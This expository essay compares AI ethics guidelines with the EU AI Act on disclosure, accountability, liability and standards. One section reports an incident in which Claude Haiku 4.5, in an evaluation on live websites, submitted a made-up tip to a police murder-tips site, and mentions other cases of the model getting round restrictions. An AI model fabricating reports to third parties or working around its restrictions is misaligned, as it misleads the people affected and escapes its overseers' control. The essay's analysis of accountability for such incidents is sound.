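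*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, found that labels made no significant difference to how far AI-written messages changed people's minds, even though more than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it. The researchers gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policies. They told some that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and showed the rest no label. On average, the messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points. Labels therefore offer little protection against a persuasive but misleading argument, though they did not necessarily fail, since a good argument is no worse because a machine wrote it.

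Ignoring a warning is harder to defend when it concerns a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed participants fake videos of people confessing to wrongdoing. Many relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even after a warning that the video was fake, and even if they believed it was fake. A label may therefore satisfy Article 50 without undoing the damage to the person in the video.

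In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not say it was a machine sold as much as proficient employees. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curter and thought it less knowledgeable, although it followed the same script.

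That experiment predates today's language models, and people who now talk to chatbots every day might react less strongly. Still, it supports making disclosure legally required rather than voluntary. If disclosure reduces sales, a company that follows an ethics guideline loses customers to competitors that ignore it. A rule that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage. The experiment also shows that a notice can put people off a service that would have suited them, a drawback that the ethics texts do not discuss.

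### What the law did not take up

Article 50 does not include the EU Guidelines' option to choose a human instead. A customer who learns that a helpdesk is a chatbot can end the conversation, but Article 50 gives her no right to reach an employee. The GDPR's right to human intervention does not cover ordinary conversations. If she needs to report a lost bank card and can reach only the chatbot, she has to use it even though she knows it is a machine.

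Article 50 also omits the EU Guidelines' requirement that people be told about a system's capabilities and limits. A chatbot that says it is an AI complies with Article 50(1), even if it does not mention that it often gets tax questions wrong. Similarly, Bontcheva and colleagues state that labels for deepfakes and published text are not meant to show whether the content is trustworthy.

Article 50 does not prohibit human-like design either. A company may give its chatbot a human name, a warm voice and a realistic face if it discloses that the chatbot is a machine. In the Commission's view, such features make a system's nature less obvious, so it needs a notice. Under Walsh's proposal, the company would also have had to change the design if people were still likely to mistake the chatbot for a person.

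## Accountability: records, audits, redress and liability

A customer may know she is talking to a machine but not know who will answer for what it tells her. EAD and the EU Guidelines treat this as a question of accountability, a word people also use to mean causing an outcome, being responsible for it, or being legally liable for it.

Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency. It rates a woman's chest pain as minor, a nurse sends her to the waiting room, and she has a heart attack there. The company that made the software had trained it mostly on men's records. The low rating, the unbalanced records and the nurse's decision to follow the rating all contributed to the outcome, but people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what could happen. An engineer who noticed the lack of women's records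 and said nothing would be responsible by this standard, while the nurse, who had no reason to doubt the software, may not be.

Accountability means that someone has to explain and justify what happened when a person or body entitled to an explanation asks for one, and can face consequences. The hospital's medical director may have to do this even without having made a mistake. Legal liability means that a court can order someone to pay compensation, or an authority can impose a penalty. A company can be liable even if nobody there was at fault, and an engineer who was at fault may pay nothing because the employer is liable instead.

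### The responsibility gap

The IEEE Initiative's further reading on accountability includes *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Matthias starts from the traditional view that a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does because they can control and predict it. A machine that learns from experience changes the rules it follows, so even its manufacturer cannot predict its behaviour, even in principle. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer or operator responsible for that behaviour. The machine cannot be blamed either, so nobody is responsible for any harm that results. Society could avoid this gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias considers that unrealistic.

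One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not foresee the particular harm. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin make a version of this argument in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). They think it would be wrong to blame the user of a driverless car for a crash the user had no real chance to prevent. But because everyone who uses such a car exposes others to some risk, they think it is fair for users to share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance.

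The same reasoning applies to manufacturers. The company behind the hospital software could not have predicted this patient's case, but it knew that the software would misjudge some patients, and it could have tested whether this happened more often with women. This answers Matthias on who should take precautions and who should pay. It does not show that anyone is to blame when a company has taken every reasonable precaution and the software still fails. In those fewer cases, a responsibility gap remains, though the patient could still be compensated.

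### What Principle 6 asks for

EAD words its sixth principle in two ways. In the summary, a system must provide an "unambiguous rationale" for "all decisions made", while the chapter on general principles omits "all". The IEEE Initiative's reasoning is that the public often cannot tell how somebody programmed a system or what it is for. People therefore need clarity about who makes and uses it. If something goes wrong, it should be possible to divide culpability among the designers, manufacturers and operators. Four recommendations follow:

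1. Legislatures and courts should clarify responsibility and liability, where possible before anyone develops or deploys a system.
2. Designers and developers should take account of the different cultural norms of a system's users.
3. Where a technology is too new for norms to exist, its creators should develop them with governments, businesses and civil society, including insurers, investors and police. These norms can later mature into best practices and laws.
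4. Somebody should set up registers and records from which people can identify, in every case, who bears legal responsibility for a system.

The first and fourth recommendations concern who is accountable for a system. The second, on respecting users' cultures, has little to do with accountability, because a designer can follow it and still be impossible to trace after an accident.

### Whether a learned system can give an unambiguous rationale

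A bank's scorecard can have an unambiguous rationale because anyone can add up the points. Whether a neural network can have one depends on what "rationale" means.

If "rationale" means the calculation that produced the output, one always exists, and an engineer with the weights and the input can usually reproduce it. But a patient cannot learn from billions of multiplications why the software rated her pain as minor. If "rationale" means reasons that a person can understand, it is often ambiguous, because explanation programs can give different explanations for the same decision. A reason can also be clear but false, which the wording of Principle 6 does not rule out.

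On a third reading, the rationale comes from the people behind the system, who can say why they chose these training records, what tests convinced them that the software was ready, and why the hospital lets it rank patients at all. They can give this rationale however opaque the network is, and it is more useful to someone who wants to know whether anyone acted badly. But the rationale in Principle 6 is for the system's decisions, so this reading departs from the principle's wording.

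Taken literally, Principle 6 is closer to a second form of transparency than to accountability. It resembles Principle 5, which requires the basis of a decision to be discoverable, and it names nobody who must answer for the decision. EAD's chapter on law has a better formulation for courts and police forces, which it says should adopt a system only if everyone involved in its design, purchase, operation and testing maintains "clear and transparent lines of responsibility" and is open to inquiries. But EAD sets no consequences for people who fail to answer, which accountability also requires.

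The IEEE Initiative links accountability closely to transparency on the grounds that accountability is impossible without it. That is true for finding out who made a mistake, but too strong for compensation, because a law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if nobody can explain what went wrong inside it.

### Shared responsibility and legal status

Matthias feared that nobody would have enough control to be responsible, but the chapter on law describes a different obstacle, which is that so many people contribute to a system that each can blame someone else. Some may have written open-source components years earlier for another purpose. If a judge imposes a long sentence because a program wrongly rated the defendant as dangerous, the error might lie with the designer, the person who selected the data, the prosecutors who presented the score, or the judge who did not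 know what to ask. According to the IEEE Initiative, in far too many cases the answer to who is accountable is "It's hard to say", which in practice means that nobody is.

The chapter recommends settling responsibility beforehand. Designers should record which components they built and which came from elsewhere, and specify the roles and potential liabilities of the system's operators. Operators should document that they met the requirements, and contracts should state who is responsible for which outcomes. An organisation could appoint an official or a review board to oversee its use of such systems. A police force's board would have to include citizens' groups, among them representatives of defendants and victims. The chapter also advises organisations not to reward speed at the expense of accountability.

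These records are of limited use if the people affected cannot examine the system. In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Relying partly on a secret commercial program called Compas, the judge described him as "high risk" and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued on appeal that he could not test the program's validity without its code, and that it improperly considered gender. The state's supreme court held that the program's inputs, its output and studies of its accuracy were enough, and that Loomis had not shown that the score or the sentence relied on gender. EAD calls this a paradox, because he could hardly have shown that without examining the program.

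Some lawyers have suggested making machines legal persons that can own property, sue and be sued, as companies can. The IEEE Initiative advises against this for now, pointing out that a company consists of people, or is at least controlled by them, which need not be true of a machine. Personhood could also relieve designers of responsibility. A hammer manufacturer is not liable when a burglar uses a hammer to break a window. If designers could similarly argue that the machine's own decision caused the harm, they would have less reason to make it safe. The Initiative also wants governments to close any loophole in company law that would let a system acquire legal autonomy.

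The chapter suggests that governments study existing models for allocating rights and duties, including the law on property, animals, children and agents who act for others. It does not recommend any particular model. It notes that treating a system as property makes responsibility simple to allocate but ignores the system's ability to make legally significant decisions by itself.

### Nine items to register

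EAD's fourth recommendation lists nine technical items that creators and operators should register. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to record much of the same information, but mostly in technical documentation that is available to authorities but not to the public. A separate EU database, most of it public, contains much less information.

| Item in EAD | Technical documentation under the AI Act | EU database |
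|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and environment | Yes, including where the data came from and how the provider selected it | Not specifically |
| Sensors and real-world data sources | Partly, as hardware and input data | A short description of inputs |
| Algorithms | Their general logic | A short description of the operating logic |
| Process graphs | The architecture and how its components fit together | No |
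| Model features | Key design choices and the relevance of the parameters | No |
| User interfaces | A basic description | Only if the published instructions cover them |
| Actuators and outputs | The expected output and its quality | Only in general terms |
| Optimisation goals, loss functions and reward functions | What the system is designed to optimise | No |

The last item covers the mathematical measures of success that a system is trained to improve. The patient's lawyer would want to know, for example, if the hospital software was trained to shorten average waiting times rather than to avoid missing heart attacks.

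The recommendation is meant to make it possible to find out who is legally responsible, but none of the nine items it lists is a name. The EU database starts with the provider's name and contact details. Public authorities that deploy high-risk systems must also register, so the database would include a public hospital but not a private one. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section the public cannot see. EAD does not specify who should run its register or who should have access to it.

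The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Such a log might show when the hospital software rated the patient and what information it had. The Act does not expressly require the log to include the reasons for the rating, although the higher IEEE 7001 levels for investigators do. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If a patient takes a year to find a lawyer, the company may therefore still have detailed documentation of the software but have lawfully deleted the record of her case, unless another law, such as one on medical records, requires the hospital to keep it.

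These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and for listed uses such as emergency triage they begin in December 2027. Most other systems have no equivalent duties.

### Audits

The EU Guidelines divide accountability into auditability, reporting, trade-offs and redress. To be auditable, a system must allow people to assess its algorithms, data and design process. Auditors can normally be internal or external, but the Guidelines say that independent auditors should be able to examine any system that affects fundamental rights or safety.

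Under the AI Act, providers of systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, check their own systems against the legal requirements before selling them. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and many products, such as medical devices. Once a system is on the market, national authorities can demand its documentation and its training and testing data. They can also obtain the source code if other checks have proved insufficient and they need it to judge whether the system complies.

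High-risk systems are therefore auditable in that an authority can examine them, but the Act does not guarantee that anyone will. Neither the patient nor a patients' association has the right to commission an audit, although either can complain to the authority. An authority with a small staff will probably examine only a few systems a year, mostly after something has gone wrong.

### Reporting harm and protecting those who report it

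The second part of the requirement, as PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* restates it, is that organisations should identify, assess, document and minimise a system's negative effects, and be able to report on what led to an outcome and respond to it. They should assess the system's impact before and during use, in proportion to the risk. One method is red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Whistle-blowers, trade unions, campaign groups and others who report legitimate concerns should receive due protection.

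In its recommendations for courts and police forces, EAD also calls for legal protection for whistle-blowers, such as an employee who reports that the police are using facial recognition for an illegal or unethical purpose. It further proposes that governments and developers share information about errors, so that a fault found in one police force's system could be corrected in others. The EU Guidelines contain no such proposal.

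The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents", which are failures that lead, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must tell the national authority as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must also investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. If the hospital software is a medical device, the rules on medical devices govern most of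 the reporting.

The Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. If a hospital notices the low rating in time and treats the patient, the Act does not require the provider to report it. Aviation safety depends heavily on reports of near misses because they reveal faults before anyone dies. The EU Guidelines' broader wording would cover near misses, but it does not set a deadline for reports or specify who should receive them.

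Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. It covers people who learned of the breach through their work, such as employees, contractors and job applicants. It generally does not protect a campaign group that discovers a problem from outside, or an employee whose only complaint is that a lawful system is unethical. Both cases fall within what the EU Guidelines call "legitimate concerns".

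### Trade-offs and the decision not to proceed

Under the EU Guidelines, organisations should document their trade-offs and should not proceed when none is acceptable. The decision-maker is accountable for how the organisation reached each trade-off and should keep reviewing whether it is still appropriate.

Suppose the company makes the hospital's software more cautious. The software then misses fewer heart attacks in women, but it sends so many patients to the front of the queue that people with other emergencies wait longer. Someone has to decide how many delayed patients are acceptable for each heart attack caught early. Under the Guidelines, that person should record the reasons for the decision and reconsider it if the delays prove worse than expected. This requirement is one of the few in either text that applies accountability to an individual choice as well as to a system.

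The AI Act imposes no general duty to abandon a system on ethical grounds. It bans certain uses, and providers of high-risk systems must reduce the risks until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable. A provider that finds its system in breach must correct, withdraw or recall it. These duties overlap with the Guidelines where an ethical conflict concerns health, safety or fundamental rights. If the conflict concerns something else, such as the environmental harm of a more accurate model, a company can lawfully go ahead without recording a reason.

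### Who answers inside a company

A company's name in a register does not show which of its employees had the power to prevent a harm. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider's quality management system to include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. This requirement comes close to the lines of responsibility in EAD, although the Act does not say how to divide the responsibilities.

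There is more detail for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose providers must manage "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. They can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 of this code, under which a provider must allocate four responsibilities:

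- **Risk oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks, for instance through a committee of the board.
- **Risk ownership:** managing the risks that arise from one's own work, for instance as head of research.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the risk owners and checking on them, for instance as chief risk officer.
- **Assurance:** giving the board an independent view of whether the arrangements work, for instance as head of internal audit.

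The provider describes in its safety framework how it allocates the four responsibilities. It must also give the people who hold them adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which employees take a balanced approach to risk. The European Commission publication concentrates on this allocation because it found it to be the area that most needed clarification, and includes a checklist for companies.

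The separation makes it harder for a research head to approve their own work, but the people in these roles still answer mainly to their own company. The AI Act's fines apply to the provider, and the code gives an injured patient no claim against a chief risk officer who ignored a warning.

### Redress and product liability

The EU Guidelines' accountability requirement ends with redress. When a system has an unjust adverse effect, people should have accessible ways to obtain an adequate remedy, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. The AI Act provides little redress. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to an authority, and Article 86 will entitle some people to an explanation, but the Act itself creates no right to compensation.

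Compensation depends mainly on liability law, which is about to change. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market after that date. It replaces a directive from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity is exempt. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

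A patient could still find it impossible to prove a defect in an opaque program, so the Directive helps in two ways. First, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as figures from other hospitals showing that the software underrates women's chest pain. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

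The second is a set of presumptions, which the company can try to rebut. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. According to a recital, lacking a log that the law requires can count as breaking such a rule. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult for the patient, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the damage, once she shows that it is likely.

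In a traditional fault-based claim, a patient who cannot explain the software loses, so the manufacturer benefits if nobody understands it. Under the Directive, the manufacturer may instead be unable to rebut the presumption if it cannot explain its product. That answers much of Matthias's worry about who pays. According to a recital, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

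A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has excluded this defence. The standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, not what the manufacturer's own engineers knew, so it would be hard to argue that nobody could have discovered a lack of women's records.

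The Directive's larger limitation is the kind of damage it covers. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data, but not for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. The loan applicant whose bank rejected her because of her postcode therefore has no claim under it. She could seek compensation under national law, or under the GDPR if the bank breached it.

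In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and made it easier to prove that a party's fault led to a system's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to prove the fault itself. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Claims for losses outside the Product Liability Directive still depend largely on national rules, which differ on who must prove what.

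### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident in July 2026 illustrates how these texts apply when a system does something wrong but causes hardly any damage. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model came across PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders, and submitted a false tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

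Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description. Anthropic had instructed the model not to make purchases, log in, create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms. The company found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

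Anthropic published the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had exploited a software flaw or got round restrictions. It said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and it had notified every government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

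Under Principle 6 of EAD, culpability is easy to assign to an organisation, because Anthropic both created and operated Claude. It is harder to assign within the company, where different groups may have trained the model, written the instructions, allowed access to live websites and been responsible for reading the logs. Principle 6 also calls for an unambiguous rationale, which is harder to find than the organisation responsible. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. That fits the tip poorly, since no restriction blocked the form. A simpler explanation is that the model had to invent a task for a page whose main function was to collect tips, but this is an inference from the circumstances and does not meet the requirement.

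The EU Guidelines would have required more before the test, including an impact assessment of what could happen if the model filled in a form on a real site and how that might affect a murder victim's family. Testing on live websites is more realistic than testing on copies, but it exposes outsiders who never agreed to take part. The Guidelines would have required Anthropic to document that trade-off and to use copies if it could not justify the risk. After the event, the company did report the harm publicly. In response, it changed its training and, as Bot Mutiny reports, switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The Guidelines would also call for an accessible way for the police or a family to seek redress, although they would have little to claim over a tip that no investigator read.

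Very little law applied. In Pennsylvania it is an offence for someone to pretend to give the police information about a crime when they know they have none. Only a person with that knowledge can commit the offence. Claude is not legally a person, and Anthropic did not know about the tip until September, according to Novaknown. A negligence claim would normally require a loss, and there was almost none. Fortune mentions no charge, fine or lawsuit.

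EU law would probably not have required a report either, even if the site had belonged to a European police force. Anthropic has signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, and providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. But it is unclear whether Haiku 4.5 is such a model, and an unread tip is not a serious incident. A 15-day limit would not have prevented most of the delay, because such deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and then nine days to tell the police, which is within the limit.

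If a European police force had believed the tip and arrested an innocent man, he would have lost his freedom for a time, and perhaps his job and reputation. The Product Liability Directive covers none of these losses unless he also suffered a medically recognised psychological injury. He would have to sue under national law and, in most countries, prove that someone at Anthropic had been careless, using logs that only Anthropic holds. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might not have helped him obtain those logs, because its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems.

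## How voluntary texts gain legal force

In the Philadelphia case, the EU Guidelines would have called for much more than the law required. The gap is often smaller, because legislators, standards bodies, public buyers and judges can give a voluntary text legal weight. How much weight depends on the method. An ethical demand binds everyone within a statute's scope if the statute repeats it, but a mention in the preamble is not binding. Technical standards fall in between, since companies may ignore them but can gain a legal advantage by following them.

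### The seven requirements in the AI Act

The AI Act contains a version of most of the EU Guidelines' seven requirements, usually for high-risk systems only.

| Requirement in the EU Guidelines | Main articles of the AI Act | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26 | Duty for high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Duty for high-risk systems |
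| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Data quality is a duty for high-risk systems; privacy remains mostly a matter for the GDPR |
| Transparency | 11–13, 50, 86 | Documentation, logs and instructions are duties for high-risk systems; some disclosure duties also cover other systems |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 16, 27, 95 | Checks for bias and accessibility are duties for high-risk systems; diverse teams and public participation are voluntary |
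| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 | Almost entirely voluntary |
| Accountability | 17, 43, 73 | Quality management, conformity checks and incident reports are duties for high-risk systems; compensation depends on other laws |

The articles are often narrower than the requirements they resemble. Under the EU Guidelines, people in general should be able to make informed decisions about AI, but Article 14 concerns the person who supervises a high-risk system. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it. The Act's bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation, protect autonomy more widely but cover only extreme cases.

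Of the guidelines' requirements, well-being carried over least into the AI Act. No article obliges a recruitment company to measure the electricity its software uses or to consider what automated hiring does to society. As small exceptions, providers of general-purpose models must document energy consumption, and serious environmental harm counts as a serious incident. The gap is probably partly because the Act follows EU product safety law, under which a provider checks one product for dangers to health, safety and rights. A single product's effect on democracy or the climate is much harder to assess.

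The Act therefore requires a film recommendation service to meet few of the seven requirements. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that would have obliged operators of all AI systems to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles. These closely matched the EU Guidelines' requirements other than accountability. The article was dropped in negotiations with the member states, but the Act's preamble contains very similar definitions.

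### References in the recitals and Article 95

The AI Act's preamble mentions the EU Guidelines in three places. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 7*, a law firm's copy of the text, states that the common rules for high-risk systems should "take into account" the Guidelines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* lists the seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". It defines six of them but not accountability, which the Parliament's article had left out. Recital 165 encourages providers and deployers of every kind of AI system to apply elements of the Guidelines voluntarily.

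The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble, which contains the recitals, is not legally binding and cannot justify a departure from the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that authorities and courts still read the articles in the light of the recitals.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" to its deployer. A provider might argue that a table of error rates is enough. An authority could reply that transparency in Recital 27 includes "appropriate traceability and explainability", so the deployer also needs help to understand individual outputs. A court could accept this because "sufficiently" is open to interpretation. But if the authority wanted a film service to use less electricity, it could not rely on Recital 27, even though the recital mentions sustainability, because there is no article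 on this that the recital could be used to interpret.

Article 95 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 95 Codes of conduct for voluntary application of specific requirements* (2024), binds only the Commission's AI Office and the member states. It requires them to encourage companies to draw up codes of conduct. A code can extend the high-risk requirements to other systems, or it can commit the providers and deployers of any system to further goals. Those goals include the applicable elements of the EU Guidelines, lower environmental impact, diverse development teams and the protection of vulnerable people.

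The codes under Article 95 should have "clear objectives and key performance indicators", which the EU Guidelines do not require. But a company may write its own code and so choose its own indicators. The article requires no outside approval and gives no legal advantage to companies that adopt a code. It keeps the well-being requirement on the EU's agenda but does not oblige any company to meet it.

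### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Harmonised standards have a much stronger effect. Since 1985 many EU product laws have set only general requirements and left the technical detail to standards. Only three organisations can write them: CEN, CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe the usual procedure, which has the following steps:

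1. The Commission asks one or more of the three organisations to write standards, and names the articles they should support. It made its first request for AI in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025.
2. Experts draft the text. For AI they work in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, and they join through their national standards bodies.
3. The drafters add an annex that links the standard's clauses to the legal provisions they support.
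4. National standards bodies circulate the draft for comment and vote on it. This stage is the public enquiry.
5. After revisions, the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final text.
6. The Commission checks whether the standard fulfils the request and fits the law.
7. If it does, the Commission cites the standard, which means that it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

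Citation creates the presumption of conformity. If the company behind the emergency triage software follows a cited standard on logging, an authority that thinks the logs are inadequate has to prove it, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ on standards. A company that designed its own logs would have to justify them. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and the underlying duties still apply.

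The work has taken much longer than planned. The draft on logging was due to go to public enquiry in February 2025 but went in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the most important drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the organisations would skip the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. In that case, drafters would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

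One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process. It supports Article 17, which includes the duty to set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. Three parts of a draft standard, prEN 18229, correspond most closely to the EU Guidelines' demands for traceability, transparency and human oversight.

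| Standard | Subject | Stage reached | Cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Published in July 2026 | Yes |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (Article 12) | Sent to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (Article 13) | Still in development in July 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight (Article 14) | Enquiry in Germany ended on 7 October 2026 | No |

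Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, shows all three parts as unfinished in July, and none of them gives a presumption of conformity yet. The date for Germany comes from DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

EN 18286, the first standard, gives providers a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17, more than a year before that duty starts to apply, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in saying that it "changes everything". The European Commission's 2025 request restates the rule on presumption but mentions only Articles 9 to 15. On that wording, a provider that follows EN 18286 has good evidence of compliance with Article 17, but it is less certain that an authority must presume compliance.

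An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since 2023. The Commission considered using it instead but decided against it because the standard's idea of risk differs from the Act's. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI. For example, a bank can be very good at managing the risk of losing money through its loan software and still treat applicants unfairly.

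The draft on logging shows what the finished standards may look like. According to its table of contents in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), it covers events that help people analyse dangerous situations, signs that a system has changed substantially, and information that deployers need to monitor the system. It also links its general requirements to "levels of traceability", which resemble the IEEE 7001 scale for accident investigators.

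### Two judgments on the status of standards

Private organisations write harmonised standards and compliance is voluntary, so it was long unclear whether the standards were law. The Court of Justice addressed this question in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016). An Irish builder had used crushed stone under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard for such stone.

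The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once its reference is in the Official Journal. A private body had written the standard, but at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and EU legislation gave it legal effect. The Court also held that the presumption helps a product circulate in the EU's single market but does not bind a national court in a private contract dispute. So if a hospital sues the supplier of its triage software, the supplier cannot win simply by showing that it followed a cited standard.

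If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, since they own the copyright and earn money from sales. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law is. It did not rule that standards are free of copyright.

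The European Commission reads this judgment narrowly. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions remain closed. On that view, people can ask the Commission for EN 18286 but not for the working papers behind it. In Germany, anyone who wants to study the draft on human oversight has to pay DIN at least €105.20. The Commission's position fits the Court's reasoning, which relied on legal effects that a draft does not have. It is less satisfactory for people who want to influence a standard, because they have no right to read it until it is finished.

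### Why IEEE standards are outside this route

The IEEE is not one of the three recognised organisations, so the Commission cannot cite IEEE 7001 as a harmonised standard. ISO and IEC are not recognised either, but they have agreements with CEN and CENELEC that allow a European body to adopt an international standard in full. The draft on logging, for example, relies on an ISO/IEC standard on the same subject.

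In 2023, the Joint Research Centre compared a set of IEEE standards and certification criteria with the proposed AI Act. It found that several contained technical detail relevant to the Act's requirements that European drafters could use, but the comparison gave the IEEE documents no legal status.

In its later brief, the Joint Research Centre said that a standard supporting the Act must focus on risks to people, cover products as well as organisations, and contain requirements that an assessor can verify, since guidance alone cannot create a presumption of conformity. IEEE 7001 meets these criteria fairly well. It applies to individual systems, covers several kinds of harm to people, and mostly requires features that an assessor can record as present or absent.

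The main difficulty with IEEE 7001 is its low threshold for compliance. If the Commission cited the standard as it stands, a provider could claim the presumption of conformity by supplying a user manual. A European version would have to specify which level of transparency a high-risk system needs for each group. It would also need a scale for deployers, who are not among the standard's five groups, although the staff of a deployer such as a hospital might count as users.

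JTC 21 could produce such a version, because its remit allows it to consider standards from other organisations. Some IEEE material has already reached the European drafts indirectly. The draft on logging takes its definition of "life cycle" from a systems engineering standard that the IEEE publishes jointly with ISO and IEC.

### How one demand moved from users to deployers

The EU Guidelines' requirement that organisations communicate a system's capabilities and limitations went through several of these stages. In 2019 the AI HLEG wrote that organisations should explain these to "AI practitioners or end-users", such as a patient using a health app, in a way that suits how the system is used. The explanation could include the system's level of accuracy.

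When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, Article 13 required providers to give this information to "users", defined as anyone using a system under their own authority, except for personal and non-professional purposes. This definition excluded most patients and consumers. The final Act uses the clearer term "deployers", but does not change who receives the information. The legislators also adapted their summary of the EU Guidelines to match. In Recital 27, transparency includes informing "deployers" of a system's capabilities and limitations.

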